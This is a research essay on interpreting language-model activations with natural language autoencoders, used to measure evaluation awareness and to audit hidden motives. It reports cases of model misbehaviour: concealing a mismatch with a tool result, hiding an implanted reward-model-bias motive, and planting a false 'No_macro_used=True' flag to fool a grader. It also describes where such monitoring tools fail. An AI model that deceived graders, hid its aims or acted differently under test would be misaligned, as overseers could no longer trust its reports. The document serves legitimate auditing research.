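A mention of testing can arise in two ways. The model may have classified the prompt as a test, and the verbalizer reports that classification because the activation encodes it. Or the activation may encode only the prompt's wording, and the verbalizer, which is also a language model, may infer that such wording usually comes from a test. The second route relies on text inversion, the recovery of text from an activation. Torrielli and colleagues call text inversion the usual objection to tools that describe activations in words.

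*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that text inversion also makes activation oracles hard to evaluate, because an oracle can answer many questions correctly by recovering nearby text. Its remedy is to train oracles on questions they can't answer this way. This and a second change to the training data made the oracles modestly less vague and less likely to make things up.

Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor to rebuild an activation from the last 12 tokens of the source text, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA whose verbalizer received the activations of 12 consecutive tokens reached about 0.8. Its explanations quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. A verbalizer could therefore earn much of its reward by copying the last few words of the text, although ordinary NLAs mostly don't.

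### Whose knowledge a verbalizer reports

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether verbalizers provide information beyond what the text provides. It calls information privileged if a researcher can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. It studies two tools that predate NLAs. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a copy of the model without further training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the copy to answer questions and gives it every token's activations at one layer.

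The first experiment used questions, such as what currency a country uses, that earlier papers had used to show that these tools work. It compared the tools with an ordinary copy of the model that read the text and the question but saw no activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, LIT and the text-only copy both answered 64% of the questions correctly, averaged over six categories, and Patchscopes answered 38%. On Ministral-8B, the text-only copy answered 68% correctly and LIT answered 61%. LIT was better in a few categories, including athletes' sports, but had no overall advantage.

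Next, they trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from the activations, and gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary copy of Llama, which also scored 64%. A verbalizer could therefore have passed these tests by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

To find out whether verbalizers do rely on their own knowledge, the team invented people with attributes such as a home country and a favourite food, and trained the target model on their biographies. The verbalizer never saw the biographies, so it could learn these facts only from the activations. There were three versions:

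- **Matching attributes.** Each person's attributes fitted their name, so a reader could often guess them. LIT named the right country 72% of the time.
- **Shuffled attributes.** The attributes were real countries and foods, but they no longer fitted the names. LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%, and its answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the target had learned.
- **Fantasy attributes.** The people and their attributes were both made up. LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on all six attributes.

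The team then trained the verbalizer on fantasy biographies as well. LIT now averaged 24% across the six attributes when it read a target that had learned the biographies, and 27% when it read one that had never seen them. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. But a verbalizer that was reading the target's knowledge should have done much worse on the target that had none.

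These experiments used models with 8 billion parameters and less training on activations than an NLA gets. They also tested stored facts, whereas a model's suspicion that it is being tested is a reaction to the current prompt. The concern still applies to NLAs, because an NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target and shares most of its knowledge. If the target can recognize the format of SWE-bench, so can the verbalizer. When an explanation names SWE-bench, we can't tell from the name alone which of the two recognized it.

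Li and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to find inputs on which the two models give different answers and check whether the verbalizer's answer matches the target's. Torrielli and colleagues' secret-word experiment comes close to this, because the verbalizer tended to name each version's own word. Text inversion can't explain that result, because every version had the same text, so inverting it would have given the same answer each time.

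Both this and the shuffled biographies used ordinary words, so it isn't clear why only this worked. One possible reason is that a model trained to hint at the moon in every reply represents "moon" strongly almost all the time, while a model may barely represent someone's favourite food until it has to use that fact. If so, a verbalizer is more likely to report a concept the model represents constantly than a fact it has only stored. Suspicion of a test probably behaves more like a constant concept in some transcripts and more like a stored fact in others.

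### Predicting what a change to the prompt would do

An auditor usually has the transcript already, so a tool is useful only if it adds to what the transcript shows. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* argues that a monitor that reads both the transcript and an activation can outperform one that reads only the transcript, but only on claims the transcript doesn't settle. Many published tests of verbalizers use claims that the transcript does settle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full input would probably score highly on all their quantitative evaluations.

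In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) chose a question whose answer isn't in the transcript. They built a pipeline called CHIVE, in which an AI investigator finds surprising behaviour in a model, proposes reasons for it, and edits the prompt to see whether the behaviour changes. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min", and renaming them "a" and "b" changed how often it made the mistake.

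Each investigation yields up to two true and two false claims that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible because the investigator considered the ideas behind them worth testing.

Agents with tools for reading activations predicted the results no better than agents that only read the transcript. The tools included NLAs, according to Bazzani and Mossing. Borderline cases can't explain the lack of improvement, because the labels leave out every edit with an effect between 15 and 50 points.

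This is evidence against the idea that explanations reveal why a model did something, but it is weaker evidence against counting mentions. An activation comes from one run on one prompt, and it may hold little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. A model could represent that it is being tested even if its activations don't contain information about whether a more realistic prompt would change its behaviour.

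Bazzani and Mossing studied a narrower version of the same problem. They showed 30 multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-8B, each with a black square next to the correct option, followed by a final question with the square next to a wrong one. When Qwen chose the marked wrong answer, they removed the square and asked again. If Qwen then answered correctly, the square had influenced it, and if it gave the same wrong answer, it had made a mistake on its own. A judge had to decide which had happened using an NLA explanation of the activation at the last square. The test set had 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty.

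In an earlier test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used similar prompts but asked about a fact in the text, whether the squares marked correct or incorrect answers. Scores on the harder test of whether a square influenced the model itself improved during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, but further training and changes to the NLA's design raised them little after that. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little more information about this influence.

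### Attributes that a model can't report from the text

The same study by Bazzani and Mossing also has some of the best evidence that explanations can add something. They chose three kinds of information that should help a model predict text but that its training as an assistant probably never taught it to state: the age group of a blog's author, the period when a book was written, and the native language of a student writing in English. They removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer.

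Qwen3-8B then guessed each attribute once from the document and once from NLA explanations of its own activations at four to eight random tokens. The researchers repeated this with 32 wordings of the question, so that the result wouldn't depend on one awkward wording. With almost every wording, Qwen guessed more accurately from the explanations than from the document.

This looks like privileged information by Li and colleagues' definition, because prompting Qwen with the text didn't reveal it. The model could pick up signs of a writer's first language to predict the next mistake, yet fail to name the language when asked.

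Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, although it judged bloggers' ages less well than the other two attributes. So the documents contained evidence that a stronger reader could find. An auditor who has Opus 4.8 may gain little from explanations of Qwen's activations on these questions. Bazzani and Mossing say that the tests suit models near Qwen's level, and that testing stronger models would require harder attributes.

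Qwen's improvement may also have come from the verbalizer's training and repeated sampling, rather than from the activations. The verbalizer is based on Qwen too, but it first trained on summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that list the features of a text most useful for predicting what comes next. It may have learned from them to notice period style or a writer's background. It also had more attempts at each document than Qwen did, because the researchers sampled eight explanations at each token, or 32 to 64 per document. Researchers could test this by training another copy of Qwen to write the same kind of summaries from the text, sampling as many of them, and giving those to Qwen instead. If the summaries helped as much as the explanations did, the activations would have added nothing.

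The choice of text-only reader therefore depends on the purpose. An auditor deciding whether an NLA is worth using should compare it with the strongest reader available, but that comparison doesn't establish what the target model represents. Opus 4.8 might infer from a transcript that the scenario is a test when a weaker target never did. Or both might recognize the test, in which case an NLA explanation that mentions it would be right about the target, even though the auditor could have got the same information from Opus 4.8.

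### What to call the state

Even if a count tracks something in the model, the verbalizer may mislabel it. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in Opus 4.6 responds to the difference between tests and real use, to steering, and to more realistic prompts. They object that these responses don't show the state is a belief about being tested, because a state that encoded artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would respond the same way.

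The objection is strongest for two of the three comparisons. Test prompts usually look more artificial than real requests, and rewriting them to be realistic makes them less artificial by design. The objection is a little weaker for steering, because the vector came from two matched prompts, one with a statement that the model was being tested and one without. A state of artificiality could explain the steering result only if the same vector also pushed the model towards artificiality. This is quite possible, since the ideas of testing and artificiality often appear together.

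Šekrst and Geld illustrate the general problem with a state that is active whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso. The state could represent Texas, those three cities, or large cities in the southern United States. A prompt about Atlanta or a small Texan town might show which one it represents, but more prompts about Dallas won't.

The grading in the NLA study partly addresses this objection, because the grader rejected explanations that only described an exam format. If the activation encoded only format, the verbalizer would have had to turn "exam format" into "benchmark" much more often for test transcripts than for real ones. It might do so, but researchers can check whether it does.

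A stronger reply is to test whether changing the state changes what the model does. In a toy setting from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the resulting difference, and it gave odd numbers more often. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so the steering didn't work just by making a word from the edit more likely. The state seems to have affected the choice as one would expect from the explanations.

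Šekrst and Geld think the steering may have acted like a prompt telling the model that even numbers incur a penalty, so the state could still be a representation of the instructions, a tendency towards certain answers or a belief. The result is also fragile, because small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus gave even numbers, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour with the public version of the model.

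The exact name of a state may matter less for safety than the objection implies. If the state is more common in tests and makes the model behave better there, the test results are misleading whatever the state represents. This is probably the best reply to the objection, but it needs evidence that the state changes behaviour in those tests, and mention rates don't provide it.

The name does matter for predicting what the model will do elsewhere. If the state represents artificial wording, a real student who pastes in an exam question will trigger it, and more realistic tests won't. If it represents the model's conclusion that it is being tested, a realistic prompt may still trigger it through some other clue.

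An experiment could separate these by varying the format of a prompt and its apparent purpose independently. Suppose the mention rates came out like this:

| | A student asks for help | The prompt says it is a test |
|---|---|---|
| Exam format | 20% | 24% |
| Conversational format | 3% | 7% |

Changing the format moves the rate by 17 points and changing the purpose moves it by 4, so the count would mostly be measuring format. The 4 points might also come from the verbalizer repeating what was in the prompt. "Awareness of being tested" would be a much better name for the count if purpose moved the rate by 17 points and format moved it by 4.

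The evidence so far supports the claim that Opus 4.6 has a state that is more common in tests and that a verbalizer often describes as awareness of a test. "Evaluation awareness" is a convenient label for this state. To call it a belief, a researcher would also need to show that it affects the model's decisions as a belief about being tested would.

### Controls and what each rules out

The six controls below deal with different alternative explanations for a gap in mention rates, so researchers will usually need more than one.

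| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A reader with only the transcript | Cues that are visible to the reader | Cues that the reader missed |
| Matched texts | Differences in topic, genre and length | The words that had to differ |
| The same text through another model | The text as the sole cause | A verbalizer that works differently on the other model |
| A second verbalizer | Habits of one training run | Text inversion and shared habits |
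| Unrelated concepts | A general tendency to elaborate on the theme | A bias towards the concept itself |
| Steering | A state that has no effect on behaviour | What the state represents |

A transcript-only reader should see the text only up to the token being explained, because later text might reveal the test. Suppose it finds signs of a test in 120 of 200 test transcripts. The NLA procedure flags 36 of those 120 (30%), 4 of the other 80 (5%), and 5% of user transcripts. Overall, it flags 20% of test transcripts, but the entire gap between test and user transcripts comes from those where the reader found signs. The model may have noticed those signs too, but the verbalizer could have produced the same count by inferring a test from the wording. A flag rate of 20% among the other 80 transcripts would be much stronger evidence that the counts reflect the model's state, because the reader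 found no signs of a test in them.

Two versions of a text match most closely when they differ only early in the prompt and the later text is identical, so that the tokens being explained are the same in both. If the model writes its own response to each prompt, the responses may differ in length and wording. The researcher can avoid this by feeding the model the same written response after both prompts, although the model might not have written that response itself.

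Running the same text through another model is the only control here that changes the model while keeping every word fixed. A researcher could run the test and user transcripts through an earlier version of the target and see whether the gap in mention rates is as large. If it is, the gap may come from the text, or both versions may recognize tests. If it is much smaller, the text alone can't explain the target's larger gap, provided the verbalizer works equally well on both versions.

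That condition may hold for closely related models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that an NLA can read lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model without retraining. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model they tried. They also subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and had the NLA explain the difference. The subtraction should remove most of what both models encode about the text. The explanations revealed the secret word for most of the secret-word models. On the harder task of detecting models that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned, the method did better than a baseline without access to activations but worse than the best existing methods.

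Agreement between two verbalizers is most informative when they have different tendencies, but a verbalizer built from a model unrelated to the one it reads may not work at all. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral verbalizer to read Llama's activations, it scored no more than 20% in any category, while a Llama verbalizer scored between 41% and 84%. If such a verbalizer never mentions a test, that is very weak evidence that the concept is absent.

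The wrong foreign languages were a useful control in the language-switching investigation because they shared a theme with the right one. When the concept being counted is testing, a control such as cooking would be too remote, since the verbalizer is unlikely to mention it in either condition. Better controls are things that the text might suggest but that aren't true of it, such as a school exam or the wrong benchmark. If explanations of SWE-bench transcripts mention GPQA almost as often as SWE-bench, the verbalizer is probably elaborating on a general theme of testing. If they name only SWE-bench, either the model or the verbalizer has recognized the specific format.

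Steering can check both the verbalizer and the model. Bazzani and Mossing added vectors for 58 concepts to Qwen's activations while it read ordinary web documents, then counted how often the explanations mentioned each concept. To test whether *s* is equal in two conditions, a researcher could add the same "test" vector to activations from test and user transcripts, at a layer before the one the NLA reads, and compare how much the mention rate rises in each. An injected vector may be easier to detect than a state that arises naturally, so this method is better for checking whether *s* is equal than for estimating its size.

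Šekrst and Geld propose checking the model by editing the claim and seeing whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare its behaviour with what the claim predicts. For example, if the claim is "the model suspects a test", replacing the suspicion with confidence that the situation is real should change how the model behaves in the blackmail scenario.

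## When a single explanation is still worth reading

Counting works when a researcher knows which concept to look for and the concept appears at enough tokens for a sample to catch it. Early in an investigation, the researcher may not know what to look for, and the model may represent something important at only one token in thousands. The first clue to an odd behaviour may be a strange phrase in a single explanation. Close reading is a good way to find such clues, as long as someone then checks them by another method.

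### Signals that disappear in an average

When Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over wider windows, secret words became harder to find, while fabrication became easier to find until the window was longer than the invented passage. The results differ because the two concepts last for different numbers of tokens.

The method scales each activation to length one, then averages *w* of them:

h̄ = (1/w) × Σ hᵢ / ‖hᵢ‖

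In an average over a window of *w* tokens, a concept present at only one token keeps 1/*w* of its strength, while a concept present at every token keeps all of it. Content that differs from token to token partly cancels out. If it is unrelated between tokens, its typical size shrinks by a factor of √*w*. A concept's strength relative to this other content therefore grows as √*w* while the window fits inside the passage where the concept is present. If that passage is *k* tokens long, the relative strength falls as *k*/√*w* once the window is wider than the passage.

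| Tokens averaged | Relative strength, concept at 1 token | Relative strength, concept at 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 2 |
| 256 | 0.06 | 1 |

The secret word behaves like the first concept, because explanations mention it mostly at the token that opens the assistant's turn. Fabrication behaves like the second concept. Averaging over real neighbouring tokens doesn't remove their shared topic and style, so the actual gains are probably smaller than those in the table.

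Some of the decline for secret words may instead occur because an ordinary verbalizer is never trained on averaged activations. An NLA trained partly on averages recovered more secret words from wide windows, but it also recovered more from single tokens, for reasons Bazzani and Mossing don't know. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement on wide windows came from training on averages.

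Researchers who build classifiers on activations have the same problem, and often keep the strongest signal instead of the average. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares the two approaches for detecting false statements in a model's answers. Keeping each feature's maximum across tokens worked better than averaging for all twelve combinations of model and dataset, although the average gains were about two points of AUROC or less. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses the highest-scoring token so that a long harmless context doesn't dilute a short harmful passage. It also tries a compromise between the two, averaging over every window of a fixed length and keeping the highest average. This should suit a concept that lasts about as long as the window.

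The any-of-50 rule also keeps the strongest signal, which makes it sensitive to brief states. Someone still has to read the flagged explanation to tell whether it reflects such a state or is a false alarm.

### Four explanations and the checks on them

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use explanations to generate hypotheses quickly, then test those hypotheses with slower methods. Their case studies use several kinds of check, some much stronger than others.

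#### An ignored tool result

In a test of Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and later used that answer instead of the tool's. They also mentioned deception and something being incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so averaging over the whole transcript would have almost erased those mentions.

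To check where the answer came from, the researchers used an attribution graph. This method uses a sparse autoencoder to break an activation into a few features from a large learned dictionary, then estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem, before any tool call. The model's final answer drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own. The graph supported the explanation's main claim but corrected a detail by showing that the model had not simply ignored the tool.

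The graph didn't test the references to deception. Because those references didn't appear earlier, the researchers think the model was registering the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since verbalizers often miss what an activation encodes. If an explanation mentions a plan 20% of the time when one is there, ten independent explanations will all miss it 11% of the time. Explanations of neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so they are more likely to all miss it.

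#### Replies in the wrong language

In one of the early Opus 4.6 transcripts with a language switch, the model replied in Russian to an English message that mentioned vodka. The switch did not seem to depend on the word "vodka", although it looked like the obvious cue. The explanations referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne".

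The explanations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. Little in the prompts supported this, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. If someone had translated prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, the model would have learned to look for signs of a different native language in English text. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

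No explanation mentioned training data, so the researchers inferred that link themselves. Finding the faulty data is good evidence for their account, because they had predicted a specific and unusual error. To show that the data caused the behaviour, they would have to train a model without that data. They also used explanations to trace a second behaviour to training data. In that case, the model kept giving a wrong answer, such as 48, when its own working repeatedly came to 24.

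This is probably the best case for reading explanations without a concept in mind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it is hard to imagine a question to an activation oracle that would have led them to the same observation. Someone had to notice that languages were worth counting before it was useful to count their names across five transcripts.

#### Rewriting a rhyme

Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation of the carrot couplet changed the model's rhyme about half the time. If Δ is the difference between the vectors rebuilt from the edited and original explanations, the researchers replaced the activation *h* at the line break with

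h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. At a strength of 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". But fewer than 80% of the new lines ended in "mouse" or "house", and some were barely coherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The researchers also tried replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but on the older Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA read the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The plan in Opus may have more influence at a layer the NLA doesn't read, or it may be spread over several tokens. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is wrong.

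A successful edit also may not show that the model had planned a rhyme. The edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the steering might have made that word more likely everywhere.

#### Turning a reward into a penalty

The reward-to-penalty edit avoids this problem because it never mentioned the odd numbers that the model then gave more often. The researchers generated five explanations of the activation at one token, the closing bracket of the tag that stated the reward. They edited each explanation, averaged the five resulting vectors, and steered the model at that token alone. They repeated this procedure ten times with new explanations.

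The check on one activation therefore used fifty explanations. Averaging reduces the influence of details that appear in only one explanation, but an error shared by every explanation being averaged would remain. The steered model always answered with a number, so the steering hadn't simply disrupted it.

The researchers ran a simpler check that didn't use the NLA. When they raised the reward stated in the system prompt, Opus gave even numbers more often, so the stated reward clearly affected the model's choice in this setting.

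### Finding an implanted motive

In these cases, researchers already had a puzzling transcript. An auditing game tests whether explanations also help an investigator who has to find the problem. The target was the version of Haiku 3.5 with an implanted motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and to hide the reason.

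The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to discover that the target knew its own habits matched documented flaws in reward models; listing the habits wasn't enough. In a typical winning run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and ran the NLA over the response. Some explanations, most often at the token for "Assistant", described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias.

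Agents with an NLA could win without access to the target's training data, a result the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. The NLA also helped agents that could search all of the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in either case. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected those habits.

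The advantage disappeared when agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents. They often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. The NLA also didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual habits. It mainly helped them link a habit they had already seen to the motive behind it, and one accurate explanation can be enough for that.

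The game was easier than a real audit in one important way. Earlier research had shown which layer held the target's representation of reward-model bias, so the researchers trained the NLA there. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, and the choice matters because a later layer showed only the separate habits.

The verbalizer also started as a copy of the target, so its own weights contained traces of the invented paper. An auditor can use this, because a verbalizer for any suspect model would normally start from that model. But the explanations may have been based partly on those traces as well as on the activations.

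### When no independent check exists

Šekrst and Geld object that the advice to verify explanations is "sound exactly where it is least needed". Researchers can check an explanation of a rhyme or a sum by several other methods. But they know a model's hidden aim only when somebody planted it, as in the auditing game, so for a model in public use they have no known answer to check the explanation against.

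During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and added a variable, "No_macro_used=True". NLA explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead whatever would grade the work. Anyone can confirm from the script that it contains a macro, but the script doesn't settle whether the model meant to mislead a grader, which is the part that matters for safety.

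No test could fully confirm such an aim, as the objection says, but partial tests may be more useful than it allows. Nobody planted the language-switching behaviour, yet the explanations led to a specific, correct prediction about the training data. For the macro, researchers could tell the model in the prompt that no one will check the script for macros, then rerun the task and see whether the false variable becomes less common. They could also edit the explanation and steer the model with the difference. The grader story would be much less credible if neither test changed anything and more credible if both did, although a habit learned from graded tasks might produce the same results.

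These tests need access to the model's weights, and some need its training data, so developers can run them more easily than outsiders. They are also less useful for a model that conceals an aim consistently, because its behaviour may not change in any test researchers think of.

Šekrst and Geld suggest that the more harm acting on a wrong explanation would do, the stronger the evidence for it should be. A published error rate may be enough for deciding where to look next, but a claim should pass a test on the model before it goes into an audit report. This seems right. If a check takes an hour and missing a problem would waste a week of work, a lead that is right one time in ten is worth following. A public statement that a model is deceptive needs much better support.

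They also warn that a regulator might take the absence of an alarming explanation as evidence that nothing is wrong. Even an accurate verbalizer wouldn't justify that conclusion, because it reads the activation for one token at one layer and often leaves out information encoded there.

### Why a group's rate doesn't settle one transcript

Once researchers have measured how often a concept appears in a group, they may want to apply the result to a particular transcript. In the running example, the concept is present in 40% of activations in condition A and 10% in condition B, so a mention of it is correct 87% of the time in A and 53% in B, even if the two explanations are identical.

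Among 1,000 explanations from A, 230 mention the concept. Of these mentions, 200 are right and 30 are wrong, and you can't tell from the mention rate which are wrong. Another 200 explanations don't mention the concept even though the activation encodes it, so an explanation from A with no mention still has a 26% chance of coming from an activation that encodes the concept. In B, that chance is 5.5%.

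The calculation is easier to apply to a single case with odds. A mention is ten times as likely when the concept is present (0.5 against 0.05), so it multiplies the odds by ten. In B, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 10 to 9, or 53%. Suppose a linear probe for the same concept gives a positive result five times as often when the concept is present as when it is absent. If the probe's errors are unrelated to the verbalizer's, a positive result raises the odds to 50 to 9, or 85%. Here, one independent piece of evidence about the transcript helps more than a more precise estimate of the group's rate would.

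These figures also assume that the transcript is typical of its group. The two Claude Code conversations that Anthropic's any-of-50 rule flagged were about designing evaluations. In such a conversation, the verbalizer might mention a test half the time even if the model doesn't suspect one. A mention would then be equally likely whether or not the model suspected a test, so it would provide no evidence of suspicion. An auditor who applied the average background rate for coding sessions would greatly overestimate the evidence.

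### The same problem in studies of people

Psychologists had a similar argument about human self-reports in the 1970s. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) claimed that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. They argued that people explain their own behaviour using general theories about what usually causes such behaviour.

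In one of their studies, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. The researchers expected students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" to say "Tide" more often. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the target word rose from 10% to 20%. When asked to explain their answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs. They gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide".

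If 20 of 100 students given the cue say "Tide", compared with 10 of 100 students not given it, the cue appears to have produced ten extra answers. But roughly ten of the 20 would have said "Tide" anyway, and for one of them, "My mother uses Tide" may be the correct explanation. The comparison shows that the cue had an effect, but not which students it affected.

Nisbett and Wilson had this problem when they tried to measure awareness directly. When asked specifically, about a third of the students said the word pairs had probably influenced them. For each target word, the researchers divided the number of students who reported an influence by the number who were influenced. They couldn't observe the second number, so they estimated it by subtracting the number of uncued students who gave the target word from the number of cued students who did. The ratios ranged from 0 to 244%.

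In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller argued that several of the studies had used inappropriate statistical tests, and that a reanalysis of one study showed clear evidence that people did have access to their mental processes. As Šekrst and Geld summarize the criticism, the studies compared individual reports with effects measured across groups, so they can't establish what any particular person could report.

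Group figures can show that some individual explanations are wrong or incomplete without identifying which ones. If the number influenced was estimated correctly, a ratio of 244% means that at least 59% of those who reported an influence were wrong. And if about ten of the 20 students said "Tide" because of the cue but almost none mentioned it, most of those ten left out a real cause.

In another of the studies, 52 shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but none mentioned its position. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, suggests that the position may have made the stockings look brighter to some shoppers. A shopper who said she chose the brightest pair would then be right about her reason, even though the pairs were identical. Another might give the same answer without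 knowing why she chose her pair, and the group result would be the same in both cases.

A better test compares each report with a record of what that person did. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the pictures. Many people didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Because the researchers had recorded every choice, they could identify particular explanations as wrong.

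*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* uses a similar approach to investigate where accurate reports come from. It pairs each person who made a set of choices with an observer who saw the choices and guessed how the person had made them. If people describe their own process more accurately than their observers do, they probably know something that their behaviour doesn't reveal. The observer has the same role as the reader in an NLA test who sees only the transcript.

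Tests on individuals aren't always possible. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* notes that such tests are more precise, but group comparisons let researchers study a wider range of mental processes. *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions* criticizes psychologists for often not reporting how many participants showed the effect they claim for the group. Researchers who count mentions can easily avoid this omission by reporting how many transcripts contained at least one mention, along with the average rate.

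Testing a single case is much easier with a language model than with a person. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't erase a student's memory of "ocean-moon" and ask them to name a detergent again. In their test with the black squares, Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B each question five times with the misleading square and five times without it. They kept only questions on which at least four of the five answers agreed, so they could label whether the square changed the usual answer to each one. A researcher with one suspicious transcript can do the same by removing the clue that the explanation mentions and rerunning the prompt several times. This would show whether the clue usually matters for that prompt, although the original response could still have been an exception.
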